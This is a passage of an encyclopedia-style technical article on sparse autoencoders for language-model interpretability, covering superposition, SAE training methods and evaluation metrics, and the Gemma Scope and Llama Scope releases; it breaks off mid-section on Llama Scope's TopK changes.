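# Released sparse autoencoder suites for open-weight language models

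## Sparse autoencoders and the terms used to judge them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of components, many of which a person can name. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to see which concepts a language model represents at a given word, and to change the model's behaviour by strengthening or removing particular concepts. Training an SAE takes billions of recorded internal states, and a modern model has dozens of layers that each need their own SAE. Google DeepMind, Fudan University, the company Goodfire and several other groups have therefore trained and published SAEs for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A suite is a set of such SAEs that covers many layers, positions or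 sizes for one model.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the layer's activation. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all read from and add to one running vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer does this through two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately using neurons, units that each output a single number.

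Experimenters can record all of these numbers, and can silence a neuron or force it on to see how the output changes. Working out what a neuron stands for is much harder. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a page) and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

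The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If each feature, meaning a concept the network represents, has its own direction, and only a few features are present at any one time, the network can store far more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. The researchers demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was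 absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and they offer three working definitions of a feature without insisting on any. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses their toy model to distinguish partial representation, where features overlap and some are lost entirely, from full representation, where all features are kept.

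The individual numbers in the residual stream are even harder to interpret. Rotating the whole space and building the reverse rotation into the weights that follow would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single entry of the vector to mean anything.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to train a language model without superposition, and concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the approach does not work for models trained to predict text. They consider four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on the first two, the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron that responds to two features, because it predicts better.

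### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was, recorded its activations, and trained a second network to recover the directions afterwards. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's first suite, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

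Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds an offset, which gives one score for each of M latents, the components the SAE has learned. M, the width of the SAE, is much larger than n. The function σ turns the scores into strengths, most of them zero. Each latent also has a column of W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, sums the results, and adds a constant. Older papers use "feature" both for a learned component and for the concept in the model that it may match. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" only for the component, because it is an open question whether the two coincide.

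Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part, S, grows with the use of latents, and the number λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for fewer active latents.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of S. Suppose an SAE has three latents with decoder directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), and the activation is (3,4). The first two latents reconstruct it exactly at strengths 3 and 4, and so does the third alone at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6,0.8) = (3,4). Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so S determines which has the lower loss. The single latent has the lower penalty whether S counts the active latents (1 versus 2) or sums their strengths (5 versus 7).

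The single latent may not describe the model more accurately, though. If the model has two separate concepts that often occur together in that proportion, the penalty still favors using a latent for the combination. Lieberum and colleagues raise the same concern about real SAEs.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative scores with zero and keeps positive ones. For S they used the L1 norm, the sum of the strengths. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number has no useful gradient for training. The L1 norm does, but it also makes the strengths too small, an effect known as shrinkage. In the example above, a single latent at strength s has a loss of (5 − s)² + λs,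 which is lowest at s = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the strength is 4.5 and the SAE reconstructs (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4), even though it picked the right latent. An SAE can also lower the L1 penalty without changing its output by halving every strength and doubling every decoder column. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the columns at unit length.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, dropped the sparsity penalty. Its TopK function keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, TopK balanced sparsity and reconstruction better than ReLU did, and the gap widened as the autoencoders got larger. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning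 models, chose TopK to avoid shrinkage. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same k, however simple or complex.

JumpReLU lifts that restriction by giving each latent its own threshold θ. Scores below θ become zero, and scores above it pass unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents, the L0 norm. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the loss for any one activation, so there is no useful slope to train on. The average loss over many activations does change, because a few scores lie close enough to the threshold to cross it. The paper estimates the slope of this average from scores inside a narrow window around θ. Raising a threshold reduces the penalty by λ for each latent that switches off, but also removes that latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Training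 moves the threshold towards the point where these two effects balance.

The difference between the three is easiest to see with the toy latents. If the encoder scores each latent by how far the activation extends along its direction, the scores are 3, 4 and 5 for (3,4), and 6, 0 and 3.6 for a second activation, (6,0).

| Rule | Strengths for (3,4) | Rebuilt | Strengths for (6,0) | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
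| ReLU | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 6, 0, 3.6 | (8.16, 2.88) |
| ReLU after subtracting 4.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 6, 0, 0 | (6, 0) |
| JumpReLU with θ = 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 6, 0, 0 | (6, 0) |

Plain ReLU lets weak scores through, so the reconstruction overshoots. Subtracting a constant from the scores removes the weak ones but also reduces the strength of the right latent. Training would find better weights than these hand-set ones, but it would not remove this trade-off. TopK and JumpReLU avoid it by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating their strengths.

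Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared their own JumpReLU design with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an earlier design with a separate switch for each latent, on three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and as well as TopK or slightly better. Human raters found the latents of all three about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than Gated SAEs that fire on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% of the latents in a JumpReLU SAE with about 131,000.

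### L0, FVU, delta loss and width

A trained SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues report an L0 below 300 for SAEs of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the average. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, which is an FVU of 0.35 or less.

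FVU weights errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the language model's output. Delta loss measures that effect. Researchers run the model on text, replace the true activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and record how much the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) rises. Lieberum and colleagues found that delta loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even where FVU was about the same. They suspect this is because later layers get everything through the residual stream, while one sublayer contributes only a small part of it. To interpret a delta loss, one therefore needs to know where in the model the SAE was applied.

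Some papers report the share of loss an SAE recovers compared with setting the activation to zero, a baseline that damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by this measure. Gao and colleagues preferred a harsher comparison with models trained using less compute. With the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

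A wider SAE improves on all of these scores because it reconstructs activations better at the same L0, but some of the extra latents may be dead, meaning they never fire. Roughly 65% of the latents were dead in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% at 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that gets dead latents to fire again.

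Other latents in a wide SAE result from what Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting, where one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several specialised latents in a wide one. A researcher who wants a single latent for a concept may do better with a narrow SAE, because a wide one may split the concept across several latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it. Lieberum and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

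### Reading a latent and steering with it

The latents of a trained SAE come without labels. Bricken and colleagues show how to interpret one, using a latent from a one-layer model. They collected the texts on which it fired. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98% where the activation was strong. They also found that the latent's direction raised the probability of Arabic characters, and that removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so the latent did not simply reproduce a single neuron. It missed some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired. They chose this example because it was easy to check, and most latents are harder.

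Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers rely on automatic labels. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model receives texts that activate a latent and writes a short description. A language model then uses only the description to predict where the latent will fire in other texts, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. They printed the first five results for one layer of a small model. The label for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, the one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and the one for actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, which means its predictions tended to be lower where the true activations were higher.

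High scores can also mislead. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" scored well because it included all the true cases and the test gave little weight to false positives. They expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. The labels are also based on the texts that activate a latent, so they leave out its effect on the model's output.

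Steering, which changes a model's output by adding or strengthening a direction in its activations, tests that second half. With an SAE, the researcher chooses a new strength for a latent, multiplies the change in strength by the latent's decoder direction, and adds the result to the activation. In the toy example, raising the third latent from 5 to 10 moves (3,4) to (6,8). Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they forced up a latent for errors in code, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they forced the same latent far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. Steering gives better evidence than the activating texts alone, because a latent could reflect a pattern in the text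 that the model doesn't use.

### Transcoders, probes and steering vectors

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda proposed the transcoder to describe that computation. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse middle and decoder as an SAE, but it takes an MLP sublayer's input and learns to produce that sublayer's output. Each latent has an encoder vector that determines what activates it and a decoder vector that determines what it adds to the output, so researchers can trace which latents in one layer feed which in the next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer transcoders, which jointly predict the MLP outputs of all the layers that follow.

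Linear probes and steering vectors are older tools that, according to Lieberum and colleagues, avoid the high cost and difficulty of training SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. It learns one weight per entry of the activation and returns the probability that, say, a text is in French. A steering vector is a single direction that researchers add to the activations. They often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set.

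Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to know the concept beforehand and to have examples of it. SAE training uses no labels, so its latents can include concepts that nobody thought to test for. The case for an SAE is weaker when the concept is already known, and later studies measured how the two approaches compare in that setting. Gao and colleagues made part of this comparison by fitting a one-variable probe to every latent for each of 61 classification tasks and keeping the best. Single latents did substantially better than single entries of the residual stream.

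### The position in early 2024

The SAEs of 2023 were for small models. Bricken and colleagues worked on one layer with 512 neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 and 410 million parameters. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a review from April 2024, warned that an SAE can be orders of magnitude larger than the model it is meant to explain, and that the cost might be prohibitive for larger models.

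Within two months Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that the method scales to large proprietary models. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic does not disclose. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train theirs on a single layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. That August, Lieberum and colleagues observed that SAEs on more modern models normally covered the residual stream at one layer, and that many of those models were proprietary. SAEs on one layer are enough to find and steer a latent, but following a computation from layer to layer requires SAEs or transcoders throughout the model.

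OpenAI published its code, a viewer for the GPT-4 latents, and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In the summer of 2024, outside researchers could see what activated a latent in GPT-4 but could run experiments only on GPT-2 small.

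## Gemma Scope: Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 2

On 31 July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The suite let outside researchers run layer-by-layer experiments on a then-current model, as they already could on GPT-2 small. In their announcement, Lieberum and colleagues said they covered every layer so that others could study how features change through a model and combine into more complex ones. They also listed open problems, including whether SAEs find the true concepts in a model and whether they help with practical tasks, such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), compared with fair baselines.

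### What the team released

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. An attention sublayer runs several heads in parallel, and the team recorded their outputs side by side, before the layer mixes them. Each latent's decoder direction therefore splits into one piece per head, so a researcher can see which heads contribute to it.

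Layers count from zero, and K stands for thousands of latents.

| Model | Sites and layers | Widths | Training tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | all three sites, every layer | 16K and 65K | 4 billion and 8 billion |
| 2B base | residual stream, layer 12 | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
| 2B base | residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 1 million | 16 billion |
| 9B base (42 layers) | all three sites, every layer | 16K and 131K | 4 billion and 8 billion |
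| 9B base | residual stream, layer 20 | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
| 9B base | residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 1 million | 16 billion |
| 27B base (46 layers) | residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 | 131K | 8 billion |
| 9B chat | residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 16K and 131K | 4 billion and 8 billion |

The team trained SAEs of two widths at three sites in each layer, which makes 156 SAEs for the 26-layer 2B model and 252 for the 42-layer 9B model. These 408 account for most of the main release, which the team says has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, many of them probably duplicates. For each combination of layer, site and width, the team trained several SAEs of differing sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000. They also trained one set of transcoders, for the MLP sublayers of the 2B model.

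For Gemma 2 27B, Gemma Scope covers the residual stream at only three of 46 layers, too few to follow a computation through the model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the successor suite, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27B.

The SAE weights are on Hugging Face under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows any use with attribution. The Gemma 2 models have a separate Google licence. Lieberum and colleagues also published a notebook that shows how to load the SAEs and another that implements JumpReLU training. The website Neuronpedia hosts a demo that requires no coding. The demo uses a single SAE on layer 20 of the 2B model, with a width of 16K and an L0 of 71.

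### Recording and storing the activations

The team ran the Gemma 2 models on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. They recorded the activation for every token except padding and the markers at the start and end of a text. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so the team shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would make little difference, but did not test this.

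An activation from the 9B model's residual stream has 3,584 numbers, which the team stored at four bytes each. Activations for eight billion tokens therefore take up about 100 tebibytes (TiB) for one site at one layer. All the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models came to about 17 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each). The 16-billion-token runs, the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB, which the team compares to a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

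The alternative was to store nothing and rerun the language model whenever an SAE needed data. The team calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. If one pass of the language model over the text costs 100 units and storage costs 10, three rounds of SAE training cost 110 units with stored activations and 300 without, excluding the cost of the SAE training itself, which is the same either way.

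This saving requires more than one round of training. A team that knew all its settings in advance could train every SAE during a single pass and discard the activations as it went. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to vary sparsity separately from the other settings and to retrain SAEs at will. They add that a hard limit on disk space, or disks that are too slow, would also favour regenerating the activations.

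Disk speed matters because an SAE has only one hidden layer and so processes data quickly. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of width 131K. On the residual stream of the 9B model, training one SAE at that speed requires reading about 1.2 gibibytes per second, and the team was training several per site. They therefore set up shared servers, each of which read its own slice of the data into a buffer that supplied batches to all the training jobs for that site and layer. When a job fell behind, the server could loop through the data again to supply what it had missed. This meant SAEs in the same sweep did not always train on the same data in the same order, which the team accepted for the gain in efficiency.

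The whole project, which covered two small models and part of a third, used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues estimated that it used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute needed to generate the outputs of a larger model from which Gemma 2 9B learned.

### Training and the sparsity sweep

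All the SAEs in the suite use JumpReLU with the L0 penalty. The team raised the penalty's weight λ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps and rescaled every decoder column to unit length after each step. At 45 milliseconds a batch, training one SAE of width 131K on 8 billion tokens took about 24 hours on eight chips.

They then repeated the training with other values of λ. For layer 34 of the 27B model, the suite's *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res* repository contains six SAEs of width 131K, with average L0s of 21, 38, 72, 155, 333 and 785. Users therefore have to choose between fewer active latents and a closer reconstruction. The sparsest SAE leaves a researcher about 21 latents to read per token but gives a coarser reconstruction, while the densest reconstructs much more closely but activates about 785 latents per token, which is too many to read.

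The size of activations varies by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A λ that suits one layer would therefore be far too strict or too lenient at another. To avoid tuning every SAE by hand, the team divided the activations at each site by a constant C, chosen so that their average squared length was 1. During training they also subtracted the decoder's offset b_dec before encoding. A user would then have to know C and repeat both steps, so the team folded them into the published weights:

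b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = C θ

This works because multiplying a score and its threshold by the same positive number scales the latent's strength without changing whether it fires. In training, the encoder's score was W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc, where x is the raw activation. Multiplied by C, this becomes W_enc x + b′_enc, which the published SAE computes directly from the raw activation. The strengths come out C times larger, and the decoder returns a reconstruction in the model's own units. Strengths are therefore not comparable between layers. A strength of 50 may be enormous at one layer and ordinary at another, which matters when choosing how hard to steer.

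### How well the SAEs reconstruct

The team measured reconstruction on 2,048 text sequences of 1,024 tokens each, excluding special tokens, and plotted delta loss against L0 for every SAE. The curves had the same shape throughout the 2B and 9B models and changed smoothly from layer to layer, so the method did not clearly fail at any layer.

To isolate the effect of width, the team trained residual-stream SAEs with every power of two from 16K to 524K latents at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, using the same λ values at each width. Wider SAEs had lower delta loss at equal L0, as expected, and their typical latent fired less often, although every SAE also had a small cluster of latents that fired on a very large share of tokens. The team left open whether the extra latents represent new concepts or frequent combinations of old ones, and released the SAEs at every width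 so that others could investigate.

The error also depends on a token's position in the text. It is close to zero at the start and rises steeply over the first few tokens. For attention outputs it is nearly flat after about 100 tokens, while for MLP outputs it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. On the residual stream it keeps rising and levels off more slowly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, whereas the MLP mostly handles short local patterns. Testing an SAE only on short prompts will therefore understate its error on long documents. The team's own sequences stop at 1,024 tokens.

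To find which kinds of text the SAEs handle badly, the Gemma Scope team measured delta loss on separate parts of the Pile, an open collection of text from 2020 that differs from the SAEs' training data. Delta loss was lowest on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. The team conjectures that the Europarl result arose because the training text was mostly English, in which case the SAEs would have learned few latents for concepts that matter mainly in other languages. A researcher who finds no latent for a French or Finnish construction therefore cannot conclude that Gemma 2 has no feature for it.

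Google DeepMind trained all the SAEs in 32-bit precision, but running both the SAE and the language model in 16-bit precision (bfloat16) gave almost the same delta loss. The lower precision saves a lot of memory when SAEs are inserted at many layers at once. An SAE of width 131K on the 9B residual stream has two matrices of 131,072 by 3,584, or about 940 million weights. Placing one at each of the 42 layers takes about 158 gigabytes at 32 bits and 79 at 16.

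The team also asked whether the latents active on a token matter equally. They estimated each latent's effect on the model's score for the correct next token, converted the sizes of these effects into shares p that sum to 1, and compared the effective number of latents with the actual number:

r = e^S / L0, where S = −Σ p ln p

If four latents are active and each has a share of one quarter, r is 1. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is about 2.6 and r is 0.64. Across the middle-layer SAEs, the effect became more diffuse as more latents were active, most clearly on the residual stream. This is a reason to choose a sparse SAE for explaining a prediction with a handful of latents, even though its delta loss is higher.

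The transcoders did worse than expected. At equal L0, replacing an MLP sublayer with a transcoder raised the model's loss more than replacing its output with an SAE reconstruction. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list possible causes: transcoders may scale less well to larger or newer models, JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders, other training details may differ, or one of the two implementations may contain an error. They did not test these against one another.

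An independent figure comes from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which measured an FVU of 0.267 at an L0 of 89 for one of the official SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The SAE thus recovered about 73% of the variance. Even this may be flattering, because FVU counts every direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance often lay along a single direction, mostly because of a few extremely large entries called massive activations. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, so the remaining error is spread over the small part of the variance where most of the content lies. If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance, then approximately:

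FVU outside that direction = FVU / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan measured the dominant direction's share, w, at 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.70 for the 9B model, so the error on the rest would be about 4.5 and 3.3 times the reported error, respectively. Multiplying the reported FVU of 0.267 by 4.5 gives a value above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average and hard to believe of a working SAE. The correction for Gemma Scope is therefore probably smaller. One likely reason is that massive activations tend to occur at the first token of a text, which the Gemma Scope team excluded. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan found that dropping the first position reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but they did not report the same comparison for Gemma 2.

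Delisle and Tan's study also gives some evidence on whether Gemma Scope latents would reappear if the SAEs were retrained. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared, with nearly the same decoder direction, in SAEs trained from a different random start. With JumpReLU SAEs, about three quarters did on both Gemma 2 models, compared with about a third on Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 2 was one of the most favourable families they tested. Even there, about a quarter of the most influential latents did not reappear, so a missing latent may reflect the random start as much as the model.

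### Whether people can interpret the latents

The evidence on interpretability comes from the earlier JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, whose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B overlap with the suite. They chose 81 SAEs of width 131K, covering three types (JumpReLU, TopK and Gated) at three sites on layers 9, 20 and 31, with L0s near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE without knowing the SAE's type. They read texts that activated the latent at different strengths, decided whether it mostly represented a single concept (yes, maybe or no), and wrote a short explanation where possible.

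The finding that the three types are about equally interpretable is based on 135 ratings per type, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The study could rule out large differences between types, but not small ones. The raters also saw no latents from the 2B or 27B models, or from SAEs of other widths.

In a larger automated test, the team had Google's Gemini Flash label 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, then scored the labels by correlation, much as Cunningham and colleagues had done. Average scores differed slightly between SAE types, but scores varied far more among latents within a type.

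There are two reasons to read these scores cautiously. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so a high score shows that a description fits those texts but is little evidence that it fits new ones. The team also scored an SAE with random weights. Its latents did markedly worse than the trained ones, but their average correlation was clearly above zero, so a language model can find a partly successful description even for an arbitrary direction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubted how well either test measures what makes an SAE useful in practice.

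### Base-model SAEs on the chat model

Nearly all of the suite's SAEs were trained on base models, but people mostly use chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The base SAEs would be of little help in studying a chat model if that training greatly changed its internal concepts. Earlier work on other models had found that base SAEs can often still reconstruct a chat model's activations, and Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B.

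For comparison, Google DeepMind also trained SAEs on the chat model's residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31. The team used the same pretraining text as before, but wrapped each document in the markers that normally introduce a user's message and the model's reply. They left the opening markers' activations out of the training data because these are far larger than the rest and are the same in every document.

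Google DeepMind sampled requests from the instruction data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model, and had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies. It then inserted the base SAEs and the chat SAEs in turn. Delta loss was almost as low with the base SAEs as with those trained on the chat model. On FVU, the base SAEs lagged further behind the chat SAEs but still reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

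Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. As a made-up example, suppose the chat model's activations have a variance of 110, with 100 from old features and 10 from new ones, and that SAEs trained on the base and chat models each leave 15 units of the old part unexplained. If the chat SAE captures the new features, its FVU is 15/110, or 0.14. The base SAE misses them, so its FVU is 25/110, or 0.23. If the new features barely affect the next token, delta loss is nearly the same for both.

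The team offered this as speculation and did not search for the new features. Even if they are right, delta loss could understate the importance of those features because it is an average over all tokens. A feature that decides whether the model refuses a request may matter at only one or two of them. Researchers studying refusal or flattery would be most interested in the features that chat training adds. The "chat" SAEs were also trained on web-style documents inside chat markers, not real conversations, so SAEs trained on dialogue might outperform the base SAEs by a wider margin.

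Inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' messages, as opposed to the model's own replies. The team's explanation is that chat training rewards the model for good replies but doesn't train it to predict what users will write, so it may do that poorly. Delta loss is therefore a poor measure of SAE quality on users' messages. Rescaling the chat model's activations to match the average size of the base model's did not help.

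Later tests on other models suggest that how well a base-model SAE works on a chat model depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which produces text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. When inserted into the chat model, the two kinds of SAE behaved almost identically at every tested layer except the deepest, where they differed in delta loss. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an SAE from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope suite, trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, to the last layer of the chat version. The SAE explained only half the variance on 549 test items, though the study had no chat-trained SAE to compare it with. Changing selected latents at that layer still flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tried, so some latents can be useful even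 when reconstruction is poor. The Gemma test went no deeper than layer 31 of 42, so it did not cover the final quarter of the model.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* tested a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 2B after setting 30% of the model's weights to zero, a common way to shrink a model. When the pruning method accounted for how strongly each weight's inputs fire, FVU rose only from 0.267 to 0.283. When it simply removed the smallest weights, FVU rose to 0.369 and L0 fell from 89 to 53, meaning far fewer latents fired on an average token. How well an SAE carries over to an altered model thus depends on how the model was changed as well as how much.

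Lieberum and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the base SAEs on chat conversations if a user needed a lower error. Google DeepMind did this in Gemma Scope 2, where every SAE trained on a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model.

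## Llama Scope: Fudan University's suite for Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope, a group at Fudan University released a suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) describes 256 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that cover every layer of the base model. The group hoped the suite would spare others from training the same SAEs again.

### How the count reaches 256

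The team trained at four positions in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. Three are the sites Gemma Scope uses (the residual stream after the MLP, the attention output and the MLP output), and the fourth is a transcoder. Each of the 128 combinations of layer and position has two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, which are 8 and 32 times the 4,096 numbers in an activation. The paper calls these 32K and 128K, while Google calls the larger size 131K.

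Strictly speaking, then, Llama Scope has 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders, with about 21 million latents between them.

| | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered at every layer | Llama 3.1 8B base | Gemma 2 2B and 9B base |
| Transcoders | every layer, two widths | 2B model only |
| Attention site | after the heads' outputs are mixed | before mixing, heads side by side |
| SAEs per layer, site and width | one | several, of differing sparsity |
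| Training text | SlimPajama (public) | Google's pretraining mix (private) |
| Precision in training | 16-bit | 32-bit |

Llama Scope has transcoders at every layer, which suits researchers who want to trace a computation through the MLPs of an 8B model. Unlike Gemma Scope, it does not offer SAEs of different sparsity for the same location, so a user who finds one too dense cannot switch to a sparser one. Its attention latents also do not split into separate parts for each head.

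He et al. sampled their text from SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and kept the proportions of its parts. They cut every document to 1,024 tokens, began each with the usual start-of-text marker, and left the marker's own activation out of the training data. The exclusion matters for this model in particular because its first position accounted for nearly all of the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan measured. Researchers should ignore any latents that fire on the marker, since the SAEs were not trained on its activation.

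### Three changes to TopK training

The team started from OpenAI's TopK design and made three modifications.

The first concerns how the SAE chooses which latents to keep active. A latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its strength times the length of its decoder column. Suppose one latent has strength 3 and a column of length 1, while another has strength 2 and a column of length 2. The second contributes more (4 against 3), but a TopK rule with k = 1 that ranks by strength alone picks the first. Developers usually prevent this by resetting every column to length 1 after each batch, which also requires removing the part of each gradient that would change a column's length. He and colleagues suspect that this removal adds noise to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which uses running averages of past gradients. They therefore let the columns take any length and ranked latents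 by strength times column length.

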